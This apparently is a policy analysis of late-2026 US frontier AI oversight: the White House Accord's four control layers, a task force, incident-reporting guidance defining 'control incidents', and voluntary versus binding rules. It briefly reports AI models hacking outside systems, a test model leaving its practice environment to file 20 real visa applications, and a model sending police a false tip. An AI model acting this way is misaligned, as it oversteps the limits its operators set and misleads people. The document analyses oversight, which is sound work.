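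On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers the developer's own conduct. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The Accord is a page long, plus a page of signatures, and it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

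1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor** or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

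If a model in a practice exercise reaches a real website, the controls should block it or raise an alarm. If they do neither, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should notice if the team has repeatedly missed the same failure. The board committee then has to make managers fix the controls, even if that delays a product.

The upper layers matter because managers can ignore the lower ones. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team alone would not have solved that problem, but a board committee might have if its members had been willing to overrule the executives they normally work with.

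The Accord creates no legal duty and has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations, but commits the companies to them in any case. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, have not signed it.

The same day, Trump signed an order telling the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era, and Basu reports that Trump also called on Congress to put the new term into law. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Federal usage now also applies the phrase to software that ranks job applicants, so readers can no longer tell from the term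 alone whether a federal document concerns near-term harms or catastrophic risk. The order did not change any company's duties, and existing statutes keep their wording until Congress amends them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose was to keep the country ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The task force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

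Its first case came within days. Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website, one in May and the rest in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and reported no damage to its systems.

On October 9 the task force announced that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the announcement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. If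 Trump wanted a duty that officials could enforce, he could have tried using the Defense Production Act, as Biden had.

The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility".

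The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but an attacker tricking the agent into misbehaving is a different kind of event. The guidance also covers near-misses, and the agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

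This definition is much better suited to catching early signs of a catastrophic accident than the one in California's SB 53, which counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The visa applications look like a control incident under the federal guidance, but SB 53 would not have required anyone to report them as a loss of control. However, reporting under the federal guidance is voluntary, while California can fine a company that fails to report.

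A prompt-reporting rule also can't help with incidents a company has not noticed. In another case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. With better monitoring, Anthropic could have told them two months earlier, whereas reporting the incident as soon as it was detected would have saved only days.

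Hoefer also notes that a frank report on what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident, so companies have a reason to be vague. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That is a reasonable trade if it brings in reports the government would never otherwise see, but if companies would have reported anyway, the government gives up some of its power to punish carelessness and gets nothing in return.

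### The first deadlines

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met the task force and agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which come from a White House statement.

By December 31, 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

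By January 31, 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

According to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), the roadmaps should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the companies are also to publish a process for keeping their models out of systems they aren't supposed to enter.

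These deadlines are for setting up oversight, and a company could meet all of them without finding or fixing any problems. A company has until the end of December to hire an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. The commitments remain voluntary, so the only certain consequence of missing a deadline is embarrassment. Still, anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, which wasn't possible with a general promise to be audited at some point.

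### A request to pause cryptography research

The same week showed the limits of a voluntary relationship. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency also wanted them to restrict later work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

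The companies replied on December 5 with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Two days earlier, according to The News International, the task force and all six signatories of the Accord had stated that recent advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography.

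The case for a pause is that publishing a flaw before anyone can repair it would leave banks and hospitals exposed. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A request from the NSA is also awkward, because the agency breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and may have reasons to keep a flaw secret that the public does not share.

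In this case the government got its warning without a law requiring one, as supporters of voluntary cooperation would have predicted, but it could not make the companies stop.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could have given officials that power, or at least a right to see models early. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill under which developers would give the government access to a model 45 days before releasing it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill by objecting. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, also objected to and blocked an AI bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican.

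One senator's objection can stop a bill only when its sponsor seeks unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote. The two failures are therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported either bill. They do show that contested bills are hard to pass this way, and the slower regular process requires floor time that Congress rarely gives to AI.

Other proposals were at earlier stages. The Congressional Research Service mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would provide for transparency and security testing for frontier models. It also cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. A law like the civil rights bill, aimed at near-term harms, could make testing before release a habit, though few of the evaluators' skills would carry over to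 testing for catastrophic risks.

The administration's March 2026 legislative framework for Congress covered protecting children, creators' interests, free speech and preparing workers for AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. Protecting children came first, and it is about as popular as any AI policy can be. The executive branch nonetheless acted on frontier AI hacking in June without waiting for Congress to deal with children's safety.

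The state frontier laws had survived into December. A year earlier, Trump had ordered his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would exempt state rules on child safety but not frontier laws. If Congress passed such a bill without adding federal duties to replace the state ones, voluntary federal commitments would be the only replacement for the main binding American rules on catastrophic risk.

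### First step or substitute

Supporters of the Accord already disagree about what it is. Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, who did not sign it, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump, according to Basu. Voluntary oversight could work as a ratchet if Amodei is right, but it could lead to lock-in if people in government think the matter is settled.

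The administration's first argument for voluntary measures is that they protect innovation. The June order credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. A better argument is that voluntary measures are easier to change. A law passed in June and modelled on the order would have covered only hacking, and within weeks it would have seemed too narrow. Officials could broaden voluntary commitments by calling a meeting.

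They did broaden them, as the sequence of federal measures shows.

| Measure in 2026 | Risks covered | What companies should do | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | Hacking | Offer early access to models | None |
| Accord (September) | Hacking, biological and chemical risks, models acting in unintended ways | Set up four layers of oversight | None |
| Reporting demand (October) | Incidents involving models | Disclose at once and repair harm | None |
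| Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (October) | Control incidents and near-misses | Keep logs, find causes, share information | None |
| Deadlines (December) | Model control, hacking, biological risks | Hire auditors, publish roadmaps, set standards | None |

In six months the federal agenda grew from hacking to most of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers, including models that escape control. The last column of the table didn't change. This is not yet a ratchet by Pahle and colleagues' test. Some barriers may have fallen, since agencies now have a benchmark, a definition of a control incident and regular contact with developers, but no stricter policy had followed by early December.

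Companies have their own reasons to prefer this arrangement. A promise is less burdensome than a legal duty, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the signing that safety is how companies earn trust. Anthropic said it dropped its commitment to pause partly because a careful company loses ground to its rivals. The Accord eases that problem because six rivals have now made the same promises with the same dates. But the arrangement depends on all six keeping their promises. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all six would is about 53 percent (0.9⁶).

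BGR considers the June framework "a workable starting point", though a firm that lobbies for business might be expected to say this about a voluntary scheme. Critics worry that nothing ensures the framework will lead to anything more. The task force's first meeting did not take up new laws, and a senator who opposes Warner's bill can now point to an existing process for early access. However, there is no evidence that the process prevented the bill from passing, and Congress had passed no general law on frontier models before the process existed.

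How much this matters depends on what the voluntary measures achieve by themselves. Suppose that a binding law would avert 30 percent of catastrophic harm and has a 20 percent chance of passing if there is no voluntary scheme. On average, that is worth 6 percent of the harm. Now add a scheme that averts a share *v* of the harm unless a law replaces it, and let *c* be the law's new chance of passing. The expected share averted is:

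0.30 × c + v × (1 − c)

Setting this equal to 0.06 shows how far the law's chance can fall before the scheme does more harm than good.

| Share of harm the voluntary scheme averts | Lowest chance of a law at which the scheme is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 4% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A scheme that achieves almost nothing is harmful if it makes a law even slightly less likely, while one that works fairly well is worth having even if it nearly eliminates the chance of a law.

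Nobody outside the government can yet estimate *v*, because the June framework is secret and the auditors have not reported. The companies' last deadline is January 31, about two weeks before the task force's 120 days run out, so when officials decide what to recommend, they will at least know which companies met their deadlines. If a company misses one, officials could invoke the Accord's line about laws and regulations for the first time.
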